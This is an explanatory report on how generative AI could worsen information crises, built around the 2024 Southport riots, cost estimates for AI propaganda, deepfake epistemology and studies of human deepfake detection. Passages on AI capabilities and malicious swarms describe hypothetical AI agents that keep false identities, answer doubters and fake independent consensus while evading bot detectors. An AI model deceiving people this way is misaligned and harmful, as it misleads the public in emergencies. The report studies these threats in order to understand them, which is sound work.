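# How multimodal, autonomous and deceptive AI could worsen information crises, and what the evidence shows

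## Information crises and the three AI capabilities

An information crisis is a period in which false, missing or distrusted information seriously hampers how the public or the authorities respond to an event. Rumours have long followed attacks and disasters, and most need no technology to spread. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request, may let organised deceivers do more damage in the hours before anyone knows what has happened. AI played some part in the riots that broke out in Britain in the summer of 2024, although the central falsehood appears to have come from a person.

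### The Southport riots

On 29 July 2024 an attacker killed three girls and injured several other people at a children's dance class in Southport, a town in north-west England. Police arrested a 17-year-old. The law barred anyone from publishing his name because of his age, and the rules on contempt of court, which protect trials from prejudice, limited what else the police could release. *What role did misinformation play in riots after the Southport stabbings?* (2024), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that they did give his birthplace, Cardiff. They also discussed with prosecutors whether to release information about his religious background, but released none.

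The public wanted to know who had done it and why, but almost no reliable source could answer. This was an information void, a gap between the demand for facts about an event and the supply of reliable ones. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, uses the term "information vacuum" for the period of high uncertainty immediately after a disaster. But a void can outlast the initial confusion, and a legal rule made the one in Southport last three days.

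A false name for the attacker appeared online within hours. In *From rumours to riots* (2024), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism online, traced the name to a user of X, formerly Twitter. The user had shared a screenshot of a LinkedIn post by a man who said that two of his children had been at the class and that the attacker was a migrant. The user added an Arabic-sounding name and claimed that the suspect was an asylum seeker who had come by boat the year before. Channel3Now, a website that presented itself as a news channel, then published the name in an article alongside snippets of genuine police statements. Its X account had fewer than 3,300 followers, but much larger accounts cited the article, including one with 2.8 million.

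The police did not deny the name until midday on 30 July. By 3 p.m., more than 18,000 accounts on X had mentioned it over 30,000 times. X listed it among the topics trending in the UK, and TikTok offered it as a suggested search about nine hours after the denial.

That evening rioters took over a vigil for the victims, attacked the local mosque and fought the police, injuring more than 50 officers. Far-right networks had spent the day calling people to the street, partly through a TikTok account set up for the purpose. Riots followed in other towns until 7 August, some at mosques and at hotels housing asylum seekers. Police had made more than 1,000 arrests by the time Computer Weekly's *Pakistani national arrested over Southport cyber terrorism* appeared later that month.

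### Where AI came in

Quinn and Milmo (2024) reported in *Far right How bots and AI are fuelling resurgence* that, less than three hours after the attack, an X account called Europe Invasion posted an AI-generated image of bearded men in Muslim dress, one of them brandishing a knife, standing outside Parliament behind a crying small child who wore the British flag. It had 900,000 views by 2 August. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, later examined two "likely AI-generated" images from the riots. One showed a giant in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing smaller Muslim men, with text that gave a time and place to gather. Stockwell (2026), in *Riot Starter*, describes AI-generated songs that called on people to "hunt down" groups the songs associated with the attacker. Lopes (2024), in *Melodies of Malice*, names the music generators Suno and Udio as tools that make such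 material easy to produce.

All of this was propaganda that worked like a poster. The picture outside Parliament could be effective even if nobody mistook it for a photograph, and neither the images nor the songs provided evidence about who the attacker was.

AI's role at Channel3Now is less clear. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* quotes a report by the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which found that the site's owner had set it up through a service that sells AI-written content as a source of passive income. The report also concluded that AI had been used to repackage articles to make them look more credible. So the site probably used AI to write articles, but probably not to invent the false name. Lahore police said that the web developer who ran the site on his own had copied the claim from a UK-based social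 media account without checking it. The News International's *UK riots Lahore court clears man in disinformation case* reported that an investigator told a Lahore court the developer had only "re-shared" the claim, and that the court released him. Stockwell writes that the site "originally published" the falsehood, but the Lahore findings fit ISD's order of events, in which a post on X came before the article.

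The recommendation systems of X and TikTok also use machine learning, but they predate generative AI and would have promoted a popular falsehood regardless of who wrote it. Published accounts suggest that people were responsible for the remaining steps (the LinkedIn post, the invented name and the calls to gather outside the mosque).

### Error, profit and coordinated deception

Some people who pass on a false name believe it, while others want the clicks. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), distinguishes misinformation, which people share without meaning to mislead, from disinformation, which they share in order to deceive. Neither term obviously covers a publisher who does not care whether a story is true. An influence operation is a narrower category. It is a coordinated effort to change what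 people believe or do, usually while hiding who is behind it.

Channel3Now looks like such a publisher. A Pakistani official told the news agency AFP that initial findings suggested the operator's only aim was to make money from clickbait, according to NDTV's *Pakistani Man Charged With Cyber Terrorism For False Posts*. All the major platforms now pay creators based on engagement, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025), and attention peaks when an emergency sends people looking for news. Google told the Commons committee that it had stopped the site's advertising income on 31 July, two days after the article, but did not say how much the site had earned.

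The committee also heard a more alarming interpretation. Logically, a firm that tracks disinformation, said that the site resembled Russian methods of laundering information, and the head of counter-terrorism policing said that foreign bots had "turbo-charged" the spread. The committee treated a foreign operation as possible but did not claim to have established one. The resemblance is weak evidence, because content farms and fronts for foreign states both copy other people's claims and present themselves as news. The far-right networks were coordinated, but much of what ISD describes was open recruitment under recognisable symbols, which is closer to ordinary mobilisation than to a covert operation.

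The motive affects what might stop the next case. Cutting off advertising income may deter someone who runs a website for profit but will do little to deter a state. Motive also matters for counting, because an analyst who classifies every false post after an attack as an "influence operation" will overstate how common such operations are.

People trying to find out what had happened in Southport lacked epistemic security, whatever the motives behind the false claims. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, defined this as a society's ability to avert threats to the processes behind reliable information. Seger (2026), in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, defines it more broadly as the collective ability to "yield and deal in" trustworthy information. The broader definition fits Southport better, because people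 were already short of facts before anyone lied. Merseyside Police seem to have learned from this. When a car hit crowds at a football parade in Liverpool in 2025, they released the suspect's ethnicity and nationality to prevent false claims, according to the *Fuelling hate report*. An epistemic threat is anything that endangers people's ability to gain knowledge. It can make them believe falsehoods or lose justified trust in what is true.

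### What each capability could add

Southport shows an information crisis with rather little AI in it. Three capabilities could change the first hours of the next one.

In multimodal generation, AI produces images, voices and video as well as text, all matched to one another. The false name came with no evidence from the scene. With a good video generator, whoever invented it could have added half a minute of shaky phone footage of an arrest, a bystander's voice repeating the name, and a still that appeared to show the same moment from across the road. The matching matters because a careful viewer who compared them would find that they agreed.

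The second capability is autonomy. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to results with little human direction. Automated accounts already appear in disasters. RSIS cites an analysis of discussion about earthquakes in which bot-like accounts were disproportionately active in spreading conspiracy stories. But a simple bot repeats the same claim, which became easy to rebut once the police had denied the name at midday. Agents could drop the name within minutes and switch to claiming that the police were hiding the real one. They could also answer doubters individually and keep whichever version drew the most replies. A swarm is a set of such agents with lasting false identities and a shared aim. A deceiver can use one to create synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people agree.

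Deceptive capacity is the ability of an AI system to create and maintain a false belief in a person, including a false belief about who is speaking. Suppose a local reporter messages someone who claims to be a nurse at the hospital. A human hoaxer answering fifty such enquiries will soon contradict himself or stop replying. A capable system could answer every follow-up question, stay consistent with what it had told others, and give a plausible reason for not talking by phone. A chatbot can also mislead people by mistake, without anyone setting it up to defend a false identity, as Grok, the chatbot on X, did in 2025 when it misidentified old footage from a Sudanese airport as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase.

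### From production to official response

Between making a falsehood and harming a crisis response lie several steps, and researchers have usually studied them separately.

| Link | What happens | In Southport |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Someone makes the content | An X user adds a name; others generate images and songs |
| Distribution | Accounts, websites and algorithms pass it on | Over 18,000 accounts on X mention the name by the next afternoon |
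| Exposure | People see it | 155 million impressions on X for false or unfounded claims about the attacker |
| Belief | Some of them come to think it true, or become surer of it | Not measurable from views or posts |
| Behaviour | Some of them act differently | Possibly some of the rioting |
| Official response | Authorities act differently, or later | Police issue a denial; a judge lifts the suspect's anonymity |

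Each link in the chain needs its own evidence, because most content fails at one of them. The Commons committee heard that a system for producing and tailoring disinformation can cost as little as $400, and that a simple script could produce 1,000 versions of a false message. Both figures concern only production. Those messages will reach almost nobody if recommendation systems don't promote them, and the BBC's disinformation correspondent told the same inquiry that deepfakes were effective only because algorithms had recommended them widely.

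Reach, meaning how many people or accounts saw a piece of content, belongs to the exposure link, but even as measures of exposure, reach figures need careful reading. An impression is one display on one screen, so a single user can account for dozens. The committee also repeats two press figures for the false name, 420,000 sightings across social media and a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion. The 1.7 billion is the combined follower count of the accounts and pages where the name appeared, and is roughly 25 times the population of the United Kingdom. The 420,000 may be a count of mentions. It cannot be a count of views, because ISD found a single post with the name that had 1.4 million views by 31 July.

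Seeing a claim also does not mean believing it. Journalists, fact-checkers and people who thought the story absurd all added to those totals. To find out whether a claim changed beliefs, researchers must compare people who saw it with similar people who did not. The difference in belief between the two groups is the persuasive effect.

The sources disagree most about behaviour. The committee found "overwhelming evidence" that online activity played a key part in driving the violence. Reilly (2024), in *Southport riots*, argued that people were overstating the role of social media. Andrew Chadwick, a professor of political communication, said in Full Fact's analysis that misinformation was important, but as one ingredient in a "very complicated mix". The dates support some caution about the role of the false name in particular. The first riot began hours after the police had denied the name,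 and the riots went on for six days after 1 August, when the court allowed the real name to be published. Many rioters either never heard the correction or did not much care. Later research has not settled the matter. *When lies go viral*, an academic study of the riots, describes a loop in which online falsehoods set off violence that people then recirculated as proof, so that behaviour feeds new production. It draws on 40 journalistic, institutional and investigative sources, which can show the order of events much better than cause.

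People can also act on a rumour they only half believe. In *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, Seger (2026) reports that false WhatsApp messages led customers to withdraw money from the solvent Metro Bank in 2019. Customers who doubted the messages still had reason to withdraw their money if they thought others believed them.

The authorities' response is in one respect the best documented link in the Southport case, because the judge gave his reasons. He said continued secrecy would let people "up to mischief" spread misinformation "in a vacuum". He also noted that the order would expire within days anyway, when the suspect turned 18, so the rumours were only part of his reasoning. In a natural disaster, misinformation that affects the authorities' response can do more immediate harm. York University's *AI generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses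 during emergencies* (2025) lists misallocated resources, delayed responses and late or unnecessary evacuations. Such harm does not always require a large audience, since one convincing false report to an emergency control room might be enough.

Impact is the change in beliefs, behaviour or official response that an operation caused. It therefore covers the last three links, and showing it requires proof of causation at each. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* acknowledges that there is no agreed framework for measuring impact, even for foreign state operations, which have had years of official attention.

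AI uplift is harder still, because it compares two versions of the same operation:

AI uplift = impact with AI − impact without AI

Suppose a campaign with an AI-generated poster brings 200 people to a protest, and the same campaign with a hand-made poster would have brought 190. The uplift from AI is ten people, even if millions saw the image. Nobody has measured either figure for Southport. The uplift for the Channel3Now article was probably small, since copying a rumour into a web page by hand takes a few minutes. AI may have mattered more by making it worthwhile for one man in Lahore to run a "news" site about violent incidents in other countries, which was ready to publish when the next one happened.

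## Theoretical arguments for and against a larger threat

Nobody has measured how much, if at all, AI worsened the Southport crisis, so predictions about later crises rely heavily on theory. Writers who expect a larger threat argue that AI makes propaganda cheaper, weakens recordings as evidence and lets one operator pose as many people. Sceptics reply that people's attention and appetite for falsehood limit the effect of false content, however much of it AI can produce.

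### The cost of a usable post

AI can write posts for much less than influence operations pay people to write them. One argument for a larger threat is that operators will therefore publish more posts, and that more posts will change more minds. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates how much an operator would save.

He starts with an operation in which people write everything. The cost of a post is the writer's hourly wage divided by the number of posts they produce in an hour. At $20 an hour and five posts an hour, each post costs $4.

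In the second arrangement AI produces drafts and a person reviews them. The reviewer rejects some drafts, so each usable post has to carry the cost of the rejects:

cost per usable post = (hourly wage ÷ drafts checked per hour + computing cost per draft) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

Suppose the same $20 buys an hour of reviewing, at 25 drafts an hour. Checking one draft then costs 80 cents. If half the drafts are usable, the reviewer must check two on average to get one post, which costs $1.60. Computing adds about two cents, since Musser estimates it at roughly a cent a draft.

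AI saves money as long as slightly more than one draft in five is usable. The reviewer works five times as fast as the writer, so at exactly one in five, both produce five posts an hour.

Musser took most of his inputs from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, whose staff earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. A hand-written post cost 44 cents on average. He had no figures for how fast propagandists review drafts, so he borrowed a range from studies of programmers and assumed reviewing was two to ten times as fast as writing. On average, AI saved money once a quarter of its drafts were usable, though the plausible range ran from 12% to 51%. If three-quarters were usable, an operator would save about $3 million over ten million posts, roughly two-thirds of the cost of writing them by hand.

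In 2023 Musser thought most operators would keep a human reviewer. Someone also had to find the posts worth answering and write the prompts. An agent can do both, and it can also check its draft replies against its instructions before posting them. This removes the wage from the formula and leaves only the computing cost.

| Method | Usable posts per hour | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes | 5 | $4.00 |
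| A person reviews AI drafts | 12.5 | $1.60, plus 2 cents for computing |
| An agent drafts, checks and posts | Limited by computing power and accounts | About 2 cents |

The last row assumes that the agent discards the bad half of its drafts. An agent that cannot tell which half is bad will post everything, and half its posts will be useless or absurd. That would ruin a campaign that depends on believable characters. It would matter much less to an operator who only wants to bury a police statement under noise, and Musser notes that full automation may already have suited campaigns of distraction. The setup cost is a small obstacle. A $10,000 system pays for itself after about 2,500 posts if a hand-written post costs $4, or after about 23,000 if it costs 44 cents, Musser's figure.

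AI companies can raise propagandists' costs by identifying and banning them. Musser assumes that a propagandist would need between half an hour and two hours to get around each ban. But propagandists can also download an open model and run it without company monitoring. If that model produces usable drafts 90% as often as the company's, even ideal monitoring of the company's model adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

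The argument for a larger threat is weakest where it assumes that more posts will have more impact. Musser's formula covers only writing, and he points out that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing its content. If an operation spent $20,000 on writing and $80,000 on accounts and distribution, free writing would cut its budget by a fifth. States also produced large volumes of posts before language models could write well. Musser estimates from Twitter's data releases that the group of accounts linked to Serbia and the group linked to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million inauthentic tweets before December 2021. Many of the Saudi tweets were automated quotations from the Quran, which shows that the number of posts is a poor measure of persuasion.

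Musser's calculation leaves out quality, so it may understate the benefit. Repeated wording and clumsy idioms have often exposed operations, and language models avoid both. But he doubts that propagandists always adopt the cheapest method. Some analysts predicted a wave of Russian deepfakes in the 2010s, but deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations long after the technology existed. Propaganda offices find it hard to tell whether their work changes anyone's mind, and an office whose budget depends on its headcount has little reason to replace its writers.

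In a crisis, time is scarcer than money. In the three hours after an attack, the writer in the example would produce 15 posts and the reviewer about 37, while agents could produce thousands, each adjusted to the latest police statement. This speed helps only an operator whose accounts already have readers.

### Recordings as evidence

Fakes can also do harm by making genuine recordings less informative. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, Fallis (2020) analyses this effect for deepfakes, realistic videos made with machine learning that tend to show people saying or doing things they never said or did. He uses a measure of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which a signal carries information about an event if the signal is more likely when the event has happened than when it has not. The larger the ratio between the two probabilities, the more information the signal carries.

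Before deepfakes, a clear video of a politician taking a bribe was very unlikely to exist unless the politician had taken one. Deepfakes make such a video more likely to exist even if the politician took no bribe. If viewers cannot tell fake videos from genuine ones, every video of that sort carries less information, including the genuine ones. Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless king snakes with the markings of the venomous coral snake. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains that the markings are a less reliable sign of venom where both snakes live, although the coral snake is just as dangerous as before.

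Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an event in the light of new evidence, shows how large the loss could be. Suppose there is a rumour of an explosion at a power station, and that such rumours are true 10% of the time. If there was an explosion, the chance that a video of it appears within the hour is 50%. If there was none, the chance of a convincing video is only 0.5%, because faking one takes skill and time. Then:

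P(explosion, given the video) = (0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.005) ≈ 0.92

The video raises a viewer's confidence in the rumour from 10% to about 92%. If fakes become so easy to make that one false rumour in four comes with one, replacing 0.005 with 0.25 lowers that confidence to about 18%. Out of 1,000 such rumours, 100 are true, and 50 of those produce a genuine video. The 900 false rumours would produce 225 fakes instead of four or five, so only 50 of the 275 videos would be genuine.

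These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any crisis. The calculation also assumes that viewers know how common fakes have become. A viewer who still relies on the old rate will be 92% confident that a video is real when four-fifths of such videos are fake. A viewer who has adjusted will avoid that mistake but will have lost a good source of evidence, and may dismiss footage of a real explosion. People filmed doing wrong can benefit from such doubts by calling the footage fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend.

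It is not obvious what should count towards the 25%. Harris settles on how likely fakes are to exist in a given environment, which depends on motive as well as technology. A video of a politician uttering a slur is then more suspect than one of her uttering a platitude, though both are equally easy to fake. Footage of an arrest on the day of an attack is suspect for the same reason. Harris finds it too narrow to count only the fakes already in circulation, since a convincing fake might easily have appeared a minute later. The harm also cannot depend only on whether somebody is able to make a fake, because people have always been able to lie and we still learn from what they tell us.

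Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but deny that the threat is serious. They argue that animal signals still carry information despite a good deal of cheating, because sender and receiver often both gain from honesty, other animals punish cheats, and faking some signals is difficult or takes a lot of resources. They think photography has similar protections. Most people who share a picture want to show what something looked like, news organisations penalise photographers who manipulate images, and making a convincing fake takes more work than tapping a phone to take an honest picture.

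The difficulty of making deepfakes offers less protection now than when Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote. In 2022 a convincing deepfake still required a graphics processor, editing skills, considerable time and plenty of good footage of the target. A video generator now needs only a one-sentence prompt. Atencia-Linares and Artiga conceded that photographs and videos might lose their value as signals if fakes became as easy to make as honest images. Shared interests and punishment still protect most everyday pictures, but they do little against an anonymous account in an emergency, whose owner may want to mislead people and can disappear before anyone finds out.

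They also argue that fakers depend on the public's trust in videos, so faking should level off before it destroys that trust. The same limit applies to harmless snakes that mimic venomous ones, because predators that meet too many mimics stop avoiding the pattern. The argument applies less well to a hoaxer who needs to fool a city only once and has no reason to preserve people's trust for the next hoaxer.

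Their final argument is about the consequences of mistakes. Even if most videos were fake, trusting them would be sensible as long as believing a fake did less harm than ignoring a genuine one, as would be the case if most fakes showed cats in funny situations. In an emergency, however, the same reasoning helps the deceiver. Suppose that staying at home during a real explosion at the power station would be six times as bad as leaving for nothing. A resident should then leave if the chance of an explosion is above one in seven, or about 14%. A video that raises the chance from the rumour's 10% to 18% would justify leaving, even though the resident thinks the video is probably fake. Fakes could therefore still cause evacuations after most people had stopped believing them.

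Some philosophers think that Fallis understates the problem. Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings support our trust in what people tell us. We can use them to check claims, and speakers are more careful when a recording might contradict them. In her view, recordings can do this because viewers see the event for themselves and don't have to trust whoever held the camera. Once deepfakes are common, viewers must trust the person behind the video as they would any other witness, so the video no longer provides an independent check.

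Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, replies that viewers never had this independence. They always relied on social practices for taking, editing and publishing pictures, and on penalties for people who broke the rules. He cites the long history of faked photographs. In 1871 the Paris portrait photographer Eugène Appert faked pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune by photographing actors, replacing their heads, and labelling the results with dates and names. Newspaper photographs became more trustworthy in the twentieth century largely because photographers came to treat faking as a breach of professional standards. Habgood-Coote accepts that deceptive deepfakes make videos less reliable, but he regards this as a difference of degree, since people already abused the practice. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, adds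 that better technical quality does not necessarily make a fake more believable.

Habgood-Coote's reply can be put in terms of the example, where the 25% applies to videos from any source. A news agency that telephones the power station and checks the location before publishing might publish a false video of an explosion only 0.5% of the time. If it still had a 50% chance of publishing a video of a real one, its video would again raise confidence to 92%, however many fakes strangers had posted. A weaker filter that removed nine fakes in ten would lower the rate to 2.5% and raise confidence to 69%.

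Those checks take time, though. In the first half hour the agency may have published nothing, leaving the public with only the strangers' videos. Social practices are a good answer to the worry that video will permanently lose its value, but they help less when someone has to decide now whether to leave the house.

### One operator posing as many witnesses

One quick way to check a stranger's report is to see whether other people say the same. Ten neighbours who report smoke are better evidence than one if each of them saw it. Harris extends Fallis's analysis of fake videos to fake people, which AI agents could make much harder to recognise.

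Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, set out this argument in the journal *Science*. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keeps lasting identities and memory;
- coordinates towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content;
- adapts in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses;
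- needs very little human oversight;
- can operate across several platforms.

Older bot networks repeated the same text on a fixed schedule, and investigators caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too similarly to be a coincidence. AI agents with different slang, different posting hours and memories of their own past conversations would not behave so similarly.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI swarms can create synthetic consensus, a false appearance of independent agreement. People update their opinions partly by looking at what others seem to think. A crowd's combined judgement can beat an expert's, but only if its members judge independently. A swarm can produce voices that look independent but share one author, and can place them in communities that otherwise disagree. People will then give the apparent agreement more weight than it deserves. Some will repeat the claim,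 so real people will add to the apparent agreement.

The rumour about the power station shows how large the mistake can be. At a probability of 10%, the odds of an explosion are 1 to 9. If a resident is twice as likely to report an explosion when there was one as when there was not, one report doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Each further independent report doubles them again. Ten reports multiply the original odds by 1,024, making the explosion more than 99% likely.

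Now suppose one resident runs all ten accounts. Once she has decided to post, the other nine accounts repeat the claim whether or not anything exploded, so their posts add no evidence. The ten accounts together count as one witness. A reader who knew this would stay at 18%, but one who mistook the accounts for ten neighbours would go to 99%. If the resident would have made the claim regardless of what happened, even her first post is no evidence, and the estimate should remain at 10%.

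Readers who learn to suspect swarms can mistake ten real residents for fake accounts run by one operator. Schroeder and colleagues expect users to mistake some real people for bots. They add that some operators may welcome exposure, because news of a fake crowd makes people distrust real ones.

The paper argues that these harms are most likely where recommendation systems and advertising markets reward coordinated messages and platforms do little to establish who is posting. People may limit some of the damage by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified outlets. Platforms would also have a commercial reason to act if fake conversation drove users away, although the paper suggests they would probably aim for a tolerable amount of it rather than try to remove it all.

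The evidence that swarms would succeed where human operators have failed is weaker. Schroeder and colleagues concede that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout from Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, but suggest that AI could lift the limits on cost, speed and experimentation that its staff faced. It is unclear whether those limits explain the failure. A swarm could in principle run millions of small experiments and keep whatever works, but it would mostly observe likes, replies and shares, so it might learn to provoke replies without learning to change minds. Schroeder and colleagues think that simulated swarms may be the only reliable way to study how real ones would behave.

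A crisis would help a swarm to hide. After an explosion, real people post in sudden bursts and many say nearly the same thing, so a detector that looks for unusual coordination will struggle to tell the swarm's accounts from those of residents. But newly created accounts are unconvincing as locals, so the operator needs accounts that have already posted about local matters for months. Unless the operator is a state planning its own attack, it usually cannot know in advance which town those accounts should appear to come from.

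### Limited demand and the information void

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, dispute that more or better misinformation will find an audience. A false post has no effect unless someone sees it, and people's attention is limited. The internet already holds far more misinformation than anyone reads. Most users see very little of it, while a small and very active minority consumes a great deal. Members of that minority tend to distrust institutions or to be strongly partisan, and they can already find as much misinformation as they want. Extra supply would increase its spread only if demand were unmet or supply were short, and Simon and colleagues see no evidence of either.

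They make a similar case about the quality of misinformation. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and will not notice that falsehoods elsewhere have become more polished. AI can also improve honest journalism. Reliable content is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to offset the difference. They also argue that tailoring a message to each reader does not help much, because the main obstacle is the cost of reaching people, and targeted political messages have mostly had small effects.

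After a year with many elections, Simon and Altay (2025) returned to the question in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They concluded that the large effects people had predicted for 2024 did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI. In a shorter article, *Generative AI and elections*, they again judged the concerns overblown. But election campaigns last for months and many reporters follow them, so the absence of large effects in 2024 is weak evidence about the first hours after an unexpected attack.

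The original argument also has gaps. Its evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, as its authors acknowledge. In 2023 they set aside as entirely speculative the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people at scale and then mislead them. Agents with lasting identities would do something very close to that.

An information void seems to meet the paper's condition for extra misinformation to matter. Most people who asked about the Southport attacker wanted facts, but the only name available was false. Findings about partisans who reject good information do not apply to people who have no good information available. The multiple of 20 to 100 does not apply either, because it assumes that falsehoods are rare compared with reliable reports. Where a question has as many false answers as true ones, a modest improvement in the false ones could be enough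 for them to outweigh the true ones.

But rumours can be plentiful even where facts are scarce. In Southport, a person supplied the false name within hours, and others could copy it for free. If 100,000 people are searching for an attacker's name, the first plausible false answer can reach all of them. A second competes with it, and the thousandth will probably find no readers, because by then people have settled on an answer or given up. So being first would matter more than the cheap bulk content in Musser's calculation, which may be the least useful thing that AI can add to a void.

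AI could also support rumours by fabricating evidence that people could not easily make themselves. Hoaxers often pass off old footage as new, and Simon, Altay and Mercier observed in 2023 that journalists and fact-checkers struggled more with such material than with deepfakes. However, somebody may find the original of old footage. A generated video of an arrest has no original, so a rumour that came with one might survive longer, especially if AI agents were also answering doubters. If so, AI in a case like Southport would have less effect on how many people heard the false name than on how many still believed it a day after the police had denied it.

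## Experiments and surveys on recognising AI media and trusting real media

A fabricated recording can sustain a rumour only if people believe it is genuine. Researchers test this by showing people a mix of real and AI-generated clips and asking which are which. On average, people do slightly better than chance, but their accuracy falls close to chance with the best current voice clones and videos. They also dismiss many genuine recordings as fake, which can be as harmful as believing a fake when the recording shows a real fire.

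### How generators make pictures, voices and video

Most image generators work by diffusion. In training, a neural network learns to remove random noise that a program has added to pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by the user's description. A video generator applies this process to a whole clip, so a face or a building keeps its shape from one frame to the next. The user can also supply a photograph as the first frame and have the generator produce the frames that follow, so a deceiver could start from a photograph of a real street.

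Video generators usually work on a compressed version of the clip, which makes them much faster. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) describes LTX-Video, which compresses video 192-fold and can generate a five-second clip in two seconds on one high-end processor.

Text-to-speech software reads typed words aloud, voice conversion makes one person's speech sound like another's, and speech editing changes words in an existing recording. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) calls the recent gain in naturalness "a step change" because listeners may now mistake AI-generated speech for natural speech. Cloning software extracts the characteristics of a person's voice from a sample and applies them to new words. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned each speaker's voice from only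 two recordings, using ElevenLabs, a service that offers cloning for as little as $5 a month.

Lip-syncing software takes a video of someone and redraws the mouth in each frame to match a new soundtrack. Google's Veo 3 generates pictures, speech and background noise together, so it needs no separate lip-syncing step.

These methods can remove some of the clues that people use to check a video. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) divides the clues into what people see, what they hear and what they already know. Lips that don't match the words are an obvious giveaway, but a generator that makes the video and audio together may leave no mismatch. The methods can also remove mismatches between items about the same event. If a deceiver uses one still of an arrest as the first frame of two videos, both will show the same street and clothes, and a viewer may mistake the match for independent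 confirmation.

But each extra fake also gives viewers another chance to spot a flaw. Suppose a viewer has a 60% chance of spotting a flaw in any one fake. If the flaws are independent, she has a 94% chance of spotting at least one in a set of three. If she also wrongly doubts one real clip in five, again independently, she will doubt at least one clip in a genuine set of three about half the time. Experiments have mostly tested single items, so it is unclear whether a matching set helps the deceiver more than it exposes him.

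### How often people recognise a fake

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 62%, so it was not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. People did best with audio, at 62%, and worst with text, at 52%, but the interval for audio was wide, from 38% to 83%.

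A newer meta-analysis, restricted to still pictures of faces, found almost the same result. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) reported 56.1% accuracy across 36 studies and 13,197 people, reliably above chance. Training and other help raised accuracy to 62%, and Diel and colleagues found a similar improvement, to 65%.

These averages combine crude fakes with excellent ones. *Is this real?* lists experiments on video in which accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%. Diel and colleagues finished their search in October 2024, before Veo 3 or OpenAI's Sora 2 existed.

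Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran the best general test of how well people recognise current AI video, reported in *Sure Enough to Share?* They showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each of everyday scenes about health, the environment or entertainment. Half the clips were real and half came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly.

Sarfraz and colleagues found a similar average accuracy, 60%, among 87 people who each judged 36 silent clips. Viewers identified 79% of the fakes made from a still image, but only 43% of those Veo 3 made from a written description. There were only six clips of each kind, so the gap may partly reflect the particular clips. Viewers also misjudged real footage of natural scenery about half the time.

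Neither experiment used scenes from a crisis. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. They gave the first frame of each to nine video generators, which produced about 16,000 fake continuations. Twenty reviewers labelled the clips as real, generated or uncertain without knowing where they came from. They recognised 60% of the fakes overall, but only 45% of those from Kling and 41% of those from Seedance 2.0. The reviewers averaged more than 2,400 judgements each, and people without that practice might do worse.

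AI voices are at least as difficult to recognise. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people, and 300 listeners recognised 61% of the clones. Another 304 people heard two recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one recording was a clone of the speaker in the other, they said yes about 80% of the time. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) removed breaths, noise and obvious glitches from all their recordings. Their 50 listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

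Knowing a speaker may not help people much in recognising a clone of their voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people correctly identified a clone of a professor they knew only 37% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants judged 16 recordings of scam calls and got an average of six right. They relied on emotion and delivery, which generators increasingly imitate, so a frightened voice on the phone is poor evidence that the caller is a person.

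In the largest listening study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people playing an online game made 35,532 judgements and recognised 71% of the fakes. But the game included many older speech systems. Players recognised only 61% of the fakes from commercial services, the same share as in Barrington's experiment.

### More suspicion is not better judgement

Accuracy alone does not show what kind of mistakes people make. Psychologists call it a hit when someone recognises a fake, and a false alarm when someone calls a real clip fake.

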